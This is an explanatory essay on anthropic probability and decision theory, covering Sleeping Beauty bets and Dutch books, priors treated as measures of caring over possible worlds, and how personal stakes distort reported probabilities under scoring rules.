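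Scoring rules run into the same problem as bets. Suppose Beauty reports a credence r in heads at each waking, and pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the coin landed heads and r² if it landed tails. The expected total penalty is

½ × (1 − r)² + ½ × 2r²

which is lowest when r is 1/3. If she minimises the average penalty per waking, the 2 disappears and the best report is 1/2. A quadratic score encourages honesty when there is one report, but it leaves open how to combine the penalties when there may be two.

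Beauty may bet differently if she has a different goal. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) considers a Beauty who maximises the growth rate of her wealth, so that her gains and losses compound. If the coupon cost 50p, she would spend a third of her money on coupons at each waking. When awake, she bets as she planned to on Sunday, and nobody can offer her a set of bets that guarantees her a loss.

### One chocolate or two

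Money from different wakings adds up, but it is less clear whether experiences do. *Probabilities are not the right concept* replaces the coupon with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a new random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. The p at which she is indifferent would normally be her probability of heads.

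If two pieces are twice as good as one, the bet on heads is worth ½, and the bet on the random number is worth ½ × p + ½ × 2p. The two bets are worth the same when p is 1/3.

However, if the coin landed tails, Beauty will have forgotten Monday's chocolate by the time she eats Tuesday's. She might think that having exactly the same experience twice, with no memory of the first time, is no better than having it once. She then cares only about the chance of getting at least one piece. On tails, the random number has two chances to fall below p, and it fails both times with probability (1 − p)². She is therefore indifferent when

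½ × p + ½ × [1 − (1 − p)²] = ½

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382. If the second piece were worth half as much as the first, p would be about 0.354. Matolcsi thinks two forgotten pieces are better than one but not twice as good, so his own view is somewhere in between.

A Beauty who places no value on repetition would bet like a halfer, with p equal to 1/2, if a single random number settled both wakings, because tails would then give her only one chance at the chocolate. So the figure of 0.382 depends on how the lottery works as well as on her view of repeated pleasures, and neither is evidence about how the coin landed.

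### The same price from different beliefs

So far, Beauty has chosen her policy on Sunday. If she instead decides when she wakes, her bets also depend on her decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers what its action would cause, while under evidential decision theory it considers how well things are likely to go given that it takes that action. Buying a coupon on Monday does not cause Beauty to buy one on Tuesday, but it is very good evidence that she will, because she will be in the same state of mind.

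Suppose she cares about her total winnings. If the coin landed tails, a causal reasoner counts only the 1 − x she would gain now, while an evidential reasoner counts 2(1 − x). An evidential thirder, for example, values buying at

⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3

which is positive when x is below 4/5. These are the highest prices each kind of reasoner would pay:

| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
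| Halfer | 50p | 67p |
| Thirder | 67p | 80p |

An evidential thirder bets as though heads had a probability of only 1/5, which nobody thinks is the right credence. A price of 67p fits either a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. Armstrong therefore warns that we can't infer Beauty's credence from her actions without knowing her decision theory, or vice versa.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that each decision theory has a credence that suits it. The argument uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers, and Briggs devised another against thirders. In both, a bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday and another at every waking:

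| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock: each waking | +10 | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs: Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs: each waking | −20 | +5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer thinks Hitchcock's second bet is exactly fair, so she will accept it for a tiny bonus. An evidential halfer counts both losses on tails, so she values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and refuses. The second bet in Briggs's set works against evidential thirders, who value it at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0 and will also accept it for a tiny bonus. A causal thirder counts only one gain of 5 on tails and refuses.

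Briggs also proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from any Dutch book of this kind, and concludes that causal reasoners should be thirders and evidential reasoners halfers. Zhang uses this connection to defend halfers, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

Computer scientists use similar pairings to study agents that forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs causal decision theory with thirding and evidential decision theory with double halving, and compares both with choosing the best plan at the start. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI agents should judge their actions by their expected value before the game began.

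### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) drops this assumption. In its example, researchers wake Beauty on both days, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

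Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin selects grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin selected the opposite colour.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and a grey room will follow, it is Monday and a black room will follow, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders should agree that these are equally likely, because each possible sequence includes exactly one waking in a white room. Her credence that the other day's room is the opposite colour, black, is therefore 2/3. A causal reasoner expects the second bet to pay ⅔ × 33 = 22, which is less than it costs, so she declines.

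An evidential reasoner notices that the situation is symmetrical between white and black, so if she accepts in the white room, she would probably accept in the black one too. If the second coin selected the opposite colour, she gains 9 on each day. Otherwise she loses 24. She expects to gain ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts. She also accepts the first bet, which has an expected gain of 1. These are her results:

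| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bets during it | −24 | +18 | +18 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Dutch book works because Beauty follows evidential decision theory and assumes that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in another, even when she can tell the rooms apart. In the white room, she counts the money she would win by betting in a black room. But the white walls rule out the case where she sees a black room and then a grey one, so she ignores the money she would lose by accepting the bets in that case. Becoming a thirder or a halfer would not help, since both have the same credences here.

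She could avoid the loss by treating her choices in the two rooms as unrelated, but Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable. If we see Kim be kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too.

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer warns that strange actions in such problems may have causes unrelated to the agent's beliefs. He does find that in games where the payoffs from different wakings add up, a causal thirder always achieves the highest expected payout, as calculated beforehand, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. But he doubts that this advantage settles what Beauty should believe.

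### Believing one thing and betting another

Suppose Beauty is a halfer, so she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. At each waking, someone offers her a bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. She expects that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice on both days, so accepting would lose her £20 in total. She therefore asks for £20 on heads, even though she is still 50% confident that the coin landed heads.

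The philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds that an agent's bets can differ from its beliefs in this way. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) quotes him expressing surprise that some writers adjust their theory of belief to get the right bets, "instead of just, you know, betting that way".

The same thing happens without amnesia or copies. Suppose a bookmaker tosses a fair coin in secret and will double the size of your bet if it landed tails. You should ask for 2 to 1 odds before betting on heads, even though you still think heads and tails are equally likely. Your odds differ from your credence because the size of the bet depends on the result.

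DiGiovanni mainly argues that our beliefs should not depend on how selfish we are or which decision theory we accept, and calls adjusting them to match "bizarrely ad hoc". Suppose Beauty is a causal reasoner with a credence of 1/3 in heads, and a philosophy book converts her to evidential decision theory. On Briggs's view, her credence should rise to 1/2, though she has learned nothing about the coin. If she were torn between the two theories, it would be unclear what her credence should be. Briggs's Dutch book also requires Beauty to care about what she wins on both days, so it would be weaker if she became indifferent to her other waking.

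He also denies that the guaranteed loss shows that an evidential thirder is irrational. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets lose money together and commit to refusing the second. If she can't, she will wake up thinking tails is more likely, and the second bet will look good on the evidence she then has. By then, whether she took the first bet makes no difference to the value of the second.

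This reply will not satisfy people who think a rational agent should always follow the plan that looked best beforehand. One commenter on DiGiovanni's post pointed out that many agents would choose to modify themselves to stick to such plans. If so, most agents would eventually stop updating the way he defends, which would be strange if that way of updating were correct. DiGiovanni answers that, unlike those agents, he is not bound by a predecessor's choices.

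Another objection is that beliefs serve only to guide action, so we should judge them by the actions they lead to. In reply, DiGiovanni asks us to imagine a life with only one decision. There would be no repeated bets, and no bookmaker could exploit an inconsistency, but before choosing we would still want a reasonable view of what the world was like.

Some writers accept neither Armstrong's conclusion nor DiGiovanni's. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* rejects the idea that Beauty's credences and betting odds differ, but argues that a halfer can be open to a Dutch book without being irrational.

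The disagreement matters most for questions nobody is betting on. In an example from Nick Bostrom, physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA says the larger universe is a trillion times as likely and no experiment is needed. On Armstrong's approach, someone who adds up everyone's winnings should bet at those odds, and someone who averages them should bet at even odds. Neither has to believe the larger universe is that much more likely, but the approach leaves open the question of which universe we live in.

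### What would Beauty expect to see?

Suppose the researchers tossed the coin on Sunday and left it on a table outside Beauty's room. She has no bets to make and is about to open the door. It seems she should still expect heads to some degree.

Her price for the coupon is a poor guide to this expectation. If she started averaging over a hundred strangers as well as herself, her price would rise from 50p to 66p, but she would have no reason to become more confident of seeing tails. Nor should changing her mind about forgotten chocolate affect what she expects to see. These numbers are decision weights, which reflect more than her beliefs. Armstrong can accept this, since he does not claim that the price is a credence, but he doubts that there is a better number underlying it.

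The way Beauty's price responds to evidence does not show whether it reflects her credence or a decision weight. Suppose the researchers tell her it is Monday before offering the coupon. If she cares about her total winnings, her highest price falls from 67p to 50p, just as a thirder's credence in tails would. If she cares about the average, Monday's gain on tails counts for half, because it is averaged over Monday and Tuesday. Buying at price x is then worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x)/2, so her highest price falls from 50p to 33p. This matches Lewis's halfer, whose credence in tails falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In both cases her decision weights change with evidence as beliefs would, as Ruth's did when she read her barometer.

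Counting results does not settle what Beauty's credence should be either. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, the coin would land heads about 500 times. Beauty would open the door about 1,500 times and see heads on about 500 of them. A credence of 1/3 is well calibrated if we count wakings, and 1/2 if we count experiments. Armstrong takes this ambiguity as a sign that ordinary probability has broken down.

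However, neither frequency depends on what Beauty wants. If she stopped caring about her Tuesday self, she would still see heads on a third of the occasions when she opened the door. A thirder can say that Beauty's question is about this occasion, and that she has no reason to think it differs from the other 1,499. A halfer such as Zhang will reply that the two wakings after tails belong to a single outcome and should share its probability. They disagree about how to reason from evidence, and would still disagree even if everyone agreed on how much Beauty, at one waking, should care about herself at the other.

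Matolcsi would say that Beauty's expectation is just another bet. In his view, anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means being in a situation one did not plan for. If the coin landed tails, Beauty spends that time twice, so the best use of it again depends on how she values the two wakings. This may explain why anticipation is useful, but a Beauty with nothing to plan, like Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk, could presumably still be surprised to see heads.

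Other people can work out the probability of heads from how they got their information, without knowing anything about Beauty's values. A friend who knows only that the experiment took place should give heads a probability of 1/2. Prince Probability, who picked a day at random and found her awake, should give it 1/3. Beauty did not learn that she was awake through any such procedure, so she needs a rule like SIA or SSA, which people can reasonably dispute. She can use her preferences to decide how to bet in the meantime, but they are not evidence about how the coin landed.

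## Treating a prior as a measure of caring

Everyone agreed that Beauty should believe on Sunday that the coin was fair, so the dispute was only about what she should believe when she woke. Most questions have no agreed starting point. A prior is the probability an agent gives something before taking a piece of evidence into account. An agent can use Bayes's rule to update a prior when evidence arrives, but the rule does not supply the first prior.

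### Why evidence cannot supply the first prior

*Probabilities are not the right concept* compares two hypotheses about the sun. The first is that it rises every day, and the second is that it rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. On 31 May, both fitted every sunrise on record, so by Bayes's rule the odds between them had not changed. Someone who started with even odds should have thought that night that the sun had a 50% chance of never rising again. Almost nobody thinks this way, so people must start by giving the second hypothesis a much lower probability.

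In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai considers the reply that evolution may have built sensible expectations into our genes. He thinks we can trust such expectations only to the extent that evolution works like Bayesian learning, which needs a prior of its own.

If there are infinitely many separate worlds, we cannot express total ignorance by giving them all the same weight. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. One commenter on Dai's post suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range, as when we pick a random point between 0 and 1. But "evenly" then depends on how we label the worlds. If we replace each label with its square, half of the weight falls below 0.25 instead of below 0.5.

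### Four answers

Dai treats a prior as a set of weights on possible worlds, where a world is a complete history of everything. He considers four views of what the weights mean:

| What is real | What the weights express | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Beliefs about which world is real | We know nothing about what makes one world real and not another |
| All possible worlds | Beliefs about which world I am in | Before any observation, I have no reason to favour one, but the weights cannot all be equal |
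| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | We know nothing about what makes some worlds more real |
| All possible worlds | How much I care about each world | The weights seem arbitrary, though perhaps values may be |

Dai leans towards the last view because arbitrary weights are least of a problem for it. He admits that it may only turn a hard problem about probability into another hard problem about values.

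Greaves made a similar proposal for Alice, whose caring measure covered the branches of a single universe. Alice could take her weights from quantum mechanics, but no physical theory covers all possible worlds, so the agent here has to find the weights somewhere else.

### Nine times as much care

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has defended a version of the fourth view. He thinks that every mathematically possible world exists and that none exists more than any other. He cares more about what happens in simple worlds, those with short descriptions.

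Suppose a bent coin has a 90% chance of landing heads. On Garrabrant's view, this means he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about the others. It does not mean he wants heads. He would choose a bet that pays a dollar on heads over one that pays a dollar on tails, because he gives the first dollar a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in heads would make the same choice.

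This seems to imply that nobody can be wrong about a coin. To avoid that conclusion, Garrabrant distinguishes terminal beliefs from instrumental ones, as people do with values. A terminal belief is a basic pattern of caring, such as caring more about simple worlds. A person holds an instrumental belief because they think it follows from a terminal one. Someone who doesn't know that the coin is bent may give heads a probability of 50%, because coins have usually behaved that way and worlds with regular patterns are simpler. That person has made a mistake, since 50% doesn't follow once we consider how this coin was chosen. But nothing could show that the underlying preference for simple worlds was mistaken.

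Garrabrant keeps ordinary probabilities for mathematical questions. The 10,000th digit of π is the same in every possible world, so a person who is unsure of it cannot be dividing their concern between worlds.

### What happens when the agent looks

An agent that cares about every possible world has no reason to stop caring about some of them when it sees new evidence. It chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each thing it might see. This approach is called updateless decision theory, and Dai was the first to propose it.

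Matolcsi gives an example in the comments on *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). Someone who cares about worlds with dragons and worlds without them can adopt the policy of getting a sword only after seeing a lot of dragons. Suppose Ruth gives each kind of world a weight of 0.5. In dragon worlds, 90% of her copies see dragons and 10% happen not to. A sword costs 1 unit of utility and saves 10 in a dragon world. For the copies that have seen no dragons, buying is worth

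0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 9 = −0.05

and for those that have seen dragons it is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 4.05. Ruth's best policy is therefore to buy only if she sees dragons.

If the 0.5 were a credence instead, seeing no dragons would reduce it to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Buying would then have an expected value of about −0.09, so she would still refuse. The two calculations differ only by a factor of 0.55, the total weight of the copies that saw no dragons. Ruth's caring weights never change, but her choices respond to evidence as if she had updated a belief, because she can now affect only the copies that saw what she saw.

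The two approaches differ when a choice in one world affects what happens in another. Suppose a stranger who can predict Ruth's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails. An agent that has stopped considering heads will keep its money. If Ruth still cares equally about both possibilities, and values every dollar equally, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she pays.

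Ruth can see that the coin landed tails, so she is nearly certain of it, and her weight of 0.5 on heads is not her credence. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked what that near-certainty would mean if probabilities were only amounts of care, and suggested that a probability also captures how much the agent can influence a world. But Ruth can influence the heads world by paying, so influence does not explain her near-certainty either. She seems to need a credence as well as a caring weight.

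### Simplicity as a fact about the worlds

Other writers think the worlds have an objective measure, sometimes called "reality fluid". They usually assign more of it to simpler worlds, using a prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s.

Solomonoff's prior treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints everything the agent observes. A program of n bits gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. (There are 2ⁿ programs of length n, so the weights have to shrink slightly faster than this to add up to 1, and dividing each by n(n + 1) is enough.) If it took 20 extra bits to say that the sun stops rising on 1 June, that hypothesis would start out about a million times less likely than the hypothesis that the sun keeps rising.

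UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", applies the same rule to individual moments of experience. The length of a moment's description is the number of bits needed to specify the world plus the number needed to find the moment within it. If these are 100 and 50, the moment gets a weight of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰. This helps with worlds that last forever, where random motions of matter might produce infinitely many short-lived brains with false memories of a normal life. Almost all of these brains need extremely long descriptions, so they get very little weight.

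Under a simplicity prior, a person also counts for more if they are easier to locate, which is hard to accept as a fact about reality or as a moral view. There is also an argument that outsiders could manipulate such a prior.

A caring measure can use exactly the same numbers as an objective one, but someone could be wrong about the objective one. It is hard to see how they could find out, though. A person walking across a room would notice nothing if one side contained less reality fluid than the other. Matolcsi therefore thinks we should drop the idea of reality fluid and admit that we are choosing what to care about.

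### Why does our world look orderly?

Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, agrees with Garrabrant that a multiverse without a measure is the most likely picture, but points out an odd consequence. Suppose physicists discover a very simple set of laws that fits every experiment. In one possible world, somebody interfered with Earth's history to stop orchids from evolving but otherwise left the laws alone. The people there would run the same experiments and wrongly conclude that the simple laws alone had produced their world. For all we know, we are in a similar position, and orchids exist here only because somebody interfered.

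If all these worlds exist equally, a world that looks simple probably isn't. Benya thinks we should still act as though ours is simple, because if we care mostly about simple worlds, our choices matter most there. An agent could then give nearly all its decision weight to a claim it considers improbable.

A commenter replied that most complex worlds would also look complex, so the order around us should be very surprising, and a theory that led us to expect order would have an enormous advantage. Kent made a similar point about his toy universes, where caring more about some successors gave nobody a reason to expect the evidence those successors would see. Garrabrant answers that "surprising" already assumes a measure on the worlds, and he doesn't think there is one. His position is consistent, but it explains why he would plan for order without explaining why we see it.

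Benya also doubts that anyone cares about simplicity as much as the formula requires. Suppose everyone on Earth hears a voice announce that all possible worlds exist and that they have no measure. If describing a world with this event takes 100 extra bits, the formula implies that it matters about 10³⁰ times less than the same world without the event. Benya would care somewhat less about it, but not nearly that much less. Garrabrant suggested that such intuitions come from diminishing returns. A second copy of a good thing can seem less valuable than the first, and we may wrongly carry this feeling over to worlds that have no contact with each other.

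### Is the man who expects Bigfoot mistaken?

A man who assigns a 50% chance to Bigfoot being in the next room seems to have made an error. Garrabrant can agree if the man cares about simple worlds as most of us do. The man has looked into many rooms without finding Bigfoot, so his 50% does not follow from his own terminal beliefs. But if he cares as much about worlds with Bigfoot next door as about all other worlds combined, Garrabrant can say only that the man's values are different.

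If a prior measures how much someone cares about each possible world, observations can't refute it. In the comments on Benya's post, a user named kokotajlod imagines people who disagree about which simplicity measure to use and build a huge particle collider to test their predictions. Those whose predictions fail could say that they must be in a more complicated world than the ones they care about, and that they had never predicted anything. But the result should count against their beliefs about the collider.

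One commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* objects to the word "caring". They expect the sun to rise because the norms behind learning from experience seem right, not because they care especially about worlds with sunrises. Evidence and logic may not be able to prove either a norm of reasoning or a preference, but the two are still different. A person can want to reason well about a world they would hate to live in. Another commenter adds that when we estimate the chance that Bigfoot is in the room, we are guessing whether he is there, not what probability an ideal formula would assign.

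### Caring about what suits us

If the prior is up to us, we could apparently choose one on which everything turns out well. A critic of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* called this the "wishful thinking" prior and asked why anyone would prefer the simplicity prior, on which horrible things can happen to them.

Dai replied that people do not choose what they care about in this way, just as they do not make themselves happy by deciding to give every outcome infinite utility. A person who cared only about worlds where they won the lottery would spend everything on tickets. The copies who lost would be left with nothing, and most of us care about them. Dai asked the critic to imagine a conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real. If the critic would still not put all their money into lottery tickets, Dai argued, they already care more about simple worlds. The critic thought this was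 a good point but added that they had tried wishful thinking when they were younger and it had failed, which sounds like a reason to believe something about the world.

Kokotajlod objected that a suitable choice of values can rescue any theory. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits the sun between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is large enough to contain every physically possible arrangement of matter. They could defend the teapot belief by saying that they care most about their copies in solar systems with such a teapot. Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between this and his own view. From his perspective, simple worlds really do matter more, just as killing really is wrong. Kokotajlod answered that, if so, recommending normal behaviour is no evidence for Garrabrant's view.

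Kokotajlod also suspected that Garrabrant did not really value simplicity. He argued that if someone proved that an objective measure favoured simple worlds, Garrabrant would surely go back to valuing all worlds equally, since the measure would already give simple ones more weight. Garrabrant agreed that an objective measure would replace his own, and explained that his weights are his best attempt at treating all worlds equally. If every infinite string of 0s and 1s is treated as a separate program, a program that reads only its first 10 bits accounts for one string in 1,024, while one that reads 30 accounts for about one in a billion. Equal concern for every string therefore gives simple programs more weight.

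This is a good defence against the charge of favouritism, but it makes the weights look less like a preference. A person who loves vanilla ice cream would not start loving chocolate because they learned some fact about what exists. Garrabrant would change his weights if he learned that there was a correct measure, so he seems to be using them partly as a substitute for an answer he doesn't have.

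### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Solomonoff's prior uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many such machines. On some of them, a very short program describes a world with the usual laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door.

Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. One machine can imitate another by first running a translation program of fixed length. If the translation takes 100 bits, the two machines' weights for a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to about 2¹⁰⁰. A hundred independent observations, each twice as likely on one hypothesis as on its rival, would cancel a difference of that size. Matolcsi answers that he has only limited evidence and needs to decide now whether it is safe to go next door.

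Solomonoff's prior also leaves out anything a computer could not produce. Dai asked what we should think if trustworthy aliens told us they had a device that could determine whether any program would ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this, so the prior gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

For someone who accepts the caring view, an arbitrary choice of machine may be no worse than an arbitrary taste. But in a comment on Benya's post, Dai warned against concluding that we do or should care most about simple worlds. He said the original argument for Solomonoff's prior was only that it could not be too far from the correct prior, whatever that was. Similarly, a human brain holds a finite amount of information, so how much a person cares about different worlds cannot be too far from a simplicity measure. An agent that used such a measure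 might therefore seem fairly reasonable to us and still have the wrong values.

### The exchange in 2026

Matolcsi thinks probabilities are useful for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain or when advanced AI will arrive. When he answers one, he silently assumes that the world is material and that we are not in a simulation. He will not give a probability that we are in a simulation, because his test for a probability is a bet on a distant happy planet, and it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. As with Beauty's forgotten chocolate, he would rather ask which decision is at stake. One commenter thought his objections applied to particular definitions of probability, not to probability itself, since "how likely is it?" and "how would I bet?" are different questions even when they have the same answer.

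In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi proposes Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. The agent divides its concern among many weightings of worlds and moments, giving each a fixed share. Suppose one weighting, with a share of 2%, covers every place and time in our universe. Raising the proportion that goes well from 20% to 30% would add 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the agent's score. If the universe turned out to have a hundred times as many stars, the share would still be 2%. Fixing the shares prevents the promise of an infinite reward from outweighing everything else.

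Matolcsi does not find simplicity especially lovable and gives it only 0.1% of his concern. The rest goes to other weightings, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds. He still acts much like someone who cares only about simple worlds, because his own world looks simple and a person in such a world can do little for the dramatic ones. He might influence them if, say, a god in the most dramatic world took an interest in simple worlds. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then divides it by four because they are strained. That leaves the other weightings with 0.999 × 0.001 × ¼ ≈ 0.00025 of his concern, compared with 0.001 for simplicity, so they make up about 20% of the concern he can still act on. Further adjustments, mainly for having no idea what such a god would want, reduce this to around 1%, though he says the numbers are made up.

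He can then replace the probability of a claim with the share of his influence that comes from worlds where it is true. Suppose scientists find two theories equally plausible. Both imply a million universes, each with a different value of some physical constant. On theory A, all of them can support life, and on theory B, only one can. SIA makes B about a million times less likely than A, because B implies so few observers. Matolcsi considers someone who cares mainly about three groups of inhabited worlds: those of both theories together, those of A, and those of B. If this person weights these groups 10 to 1 to 1, B gets 1/12, or 8.3%.

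Matolcsi finds this more sensible than one in a million. But if he decided to care twice as much about the separate groups, B's share would rise to 2/14, or 14%, although nobody had learned anything about physics. The result is a decision weight, which a physicist could not use to find out whether B is true. Matolcsi worries that he could adjust the weights in any puzzle until he got the answer he wanted. He proposes to check this by seeing whether different people who use the framework reach similar conclusions about new cases.

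Another 2026 post, *PSA*, rejects both an objective simplicity measure and a caring measure. It argues that the caring measure is unmotivated because our probabilities should not depend entirely on our preferences. People assume they need some measure because every event happens infinitely often across all possible worlds, and on the usual way of counting, infinity plus one is still infinity. Schmied argues in *A personal update on infinite ethics* that this way of counting leads to paralysis, since no good deed can improve a world that already contains infinite good.

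The third option in *PSA* is to use numbers for which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord has defended one such system, the hyperreal numbers, for evaluating infinite quantities. With these numbers, we could count the cases in which we would see each thing next and compare the totals. If H is an infinite hyperreal number, and heads comes next in 3H cases and tails in H, the probability of heads is 3H/4H = 3/4. The agent's preferences don't enter this calculation, so the result could be an ordinary credence.

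A commenter objected that counting fails even for a biased quantum coin, which has two results with unequal probabilities. The reply was that quantum mechanics would still supply the weights within a universe, and the new method would apply only to the larger collection of universes. The commenter found this two-level scheme less satisfying than UDASSA, which handles both levels with one rule. The proposal also does not explain why we are not short-lived brains produced by chance.

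A more basic difficulty is that the total can depend on the order in which we add up the cases. If we list infinitely many cases as heads, tails, and so on in alternation, the proportion of heads approaches one-half, but if we rearrange the same cases into a repeating pattern of heads, heads, tails, it approaches two-thirds. *PSA* suggests that the only principled order might come from a universal Turing machine, which would bring back a version of the simplicity prior and the question of which machine to use.

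## How stakes change a reported probability

Unlike weights on possible worlds, probabilities for ordinary events such as a drought or an election can be checked against a record, so a researcher can ask people for them and pay for accuracy. Proper scoring rules reward an honest report only if a dollar is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. If a dollar is worth more to her when the event happens, she does best by reporting a probability that differs from her credence.

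### The tilted report

Suppose a person has credence p in an event, and a dollar is worth w₁ to her if it happens and w₀ if it does not. If she reports r under the quadratic rule, her expected payoff is

p × w₁ × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × w₀ × [1 − r²]

A slightly higher r brings her more money if the event happens and less if it does not. The two effects balance when p × w₁ × (1 − r) equals (1 − p) × w₀ × r, so her best report is

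r = w₁p / [w₁p + w₀(1 − p)]

If an agent's credence in an event is 0.1 and a dollar is worth five times as much to her if the event happens, she reports a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36. Her reported odds are her real odds multiplied by w₁/w₀, the ratio of a dollar's value to her if the event happens to its value if it doesn't.

| Credence | Report if a dollar is worth 5 times as much when the event happens | Report if a dollar is worth 5 times as much when it does not |
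|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

Other proper scoring rules give the same result. If we divide her expected payoff by w₁p + w₀(1 − p), it becomes the expected payment of someone who has a credence of r and values every dollar equally. Under a proper rule, that person does best by reporting r, so she does too. Multiplying all the payments by ten makes no difference as long as the ratio of w₁ to w₀ stays the same. For the paralysed man's wife, with a credence of 0.1 and a ratio of 81, the formula gives 8.1/9 = 0.9.

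A tilted report changes with evidence as a belief would, just as Ruth's weight on rain does, but a long record can reveal the tilt. If the person has a ratio of 5 on every question and her credences are accurate, only about 10% of the events she rates at 36% will happen.

### A farmer and a drought

The values w₁ and w₀ can differ because of love or party loyalty, or because of money alone. Bruno de Finetti argued that if the payments are small enough, we can ignore how people value extra money less as they get richer. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that small payments are not enough, because the expert's fortune apart from those payments must also be independent of the event.

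Suppose a farmer will have $10,000 if there is a drought and $250,000 if there isn't, and x dollars have a utility of √x for her. An extra dollar is then worth five times as much to her in a drought. If she thinks a drought is 10% likely, her best report is about 36%, even if we pay her only pennies. Small payments keep the payment itself from changing what a dollar is worth to her, but a dollar's value still depends on the harvest.

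In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which first appeared in 1988, Kadane and Winkler compared three ways of getting a probability from an expert. One is a scoring rule. Another is a promissory note, which pays a fixed sum if the event happens and which the expert has to price. The third offers a choice between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known chance. They found that each method recovers the expert's credence under these conditions:

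| | Scoring rule or promissory note | Known-chance comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Utility proportional to money | Yes | Yes |
| Utility not proportional to money, no stakes in the event | Only as payments approach zero | Yes |
| Utility not proportional to money, stakes in the event | Not in general | Not in general |

The first row covers even experts with a lot of money at stake, because if a dollar is always worth the same to the expert, the stake adds a sum that the report cannot affect.

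Kadane and Winkler got particularly extreme results in an example of a market at equilibrium, and the formula suggests how this can happen. If the farmer can buy and sell drought tickets freely, she will trade until one more ticket makes no difference to her. At that point, w₁p/[w₁p + w₀(1 − p)] equals the price of a ticket that pays $1. When the payment for her report is small, her best report is therefore the market price, and so is everyone else's, whatever they believe.

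### Dice in Ouagadougou

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) tested such effects on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Each student reported probabilities for 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, so the experimenters knew the correct probabilities. The quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 francs, or about $9. In two of the seven treatments, students also got a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened.

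Someone who dislikes risk should lower her report when there is a bonus, because the bonus makes her richer if the event happens and an extra franc is then worth less to her. With the smaller bonus, a report of 25% earns 1,750 francs plus the bonus if the event happens and 3,750 francs if it doesn't, so the total is 3,750 either way. A student whose credence is 25% therefore has no reason to misreport, and one with a higher credence should report a number below it. With the larger bonus, every student should report a number below her credence.

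The students did report lower probabilities when they had a bonus, especially for likely events, and the larger bonus had a larger effect. But the effect was smaller than the theory predicted, and there was no obvious change for the least likely events.

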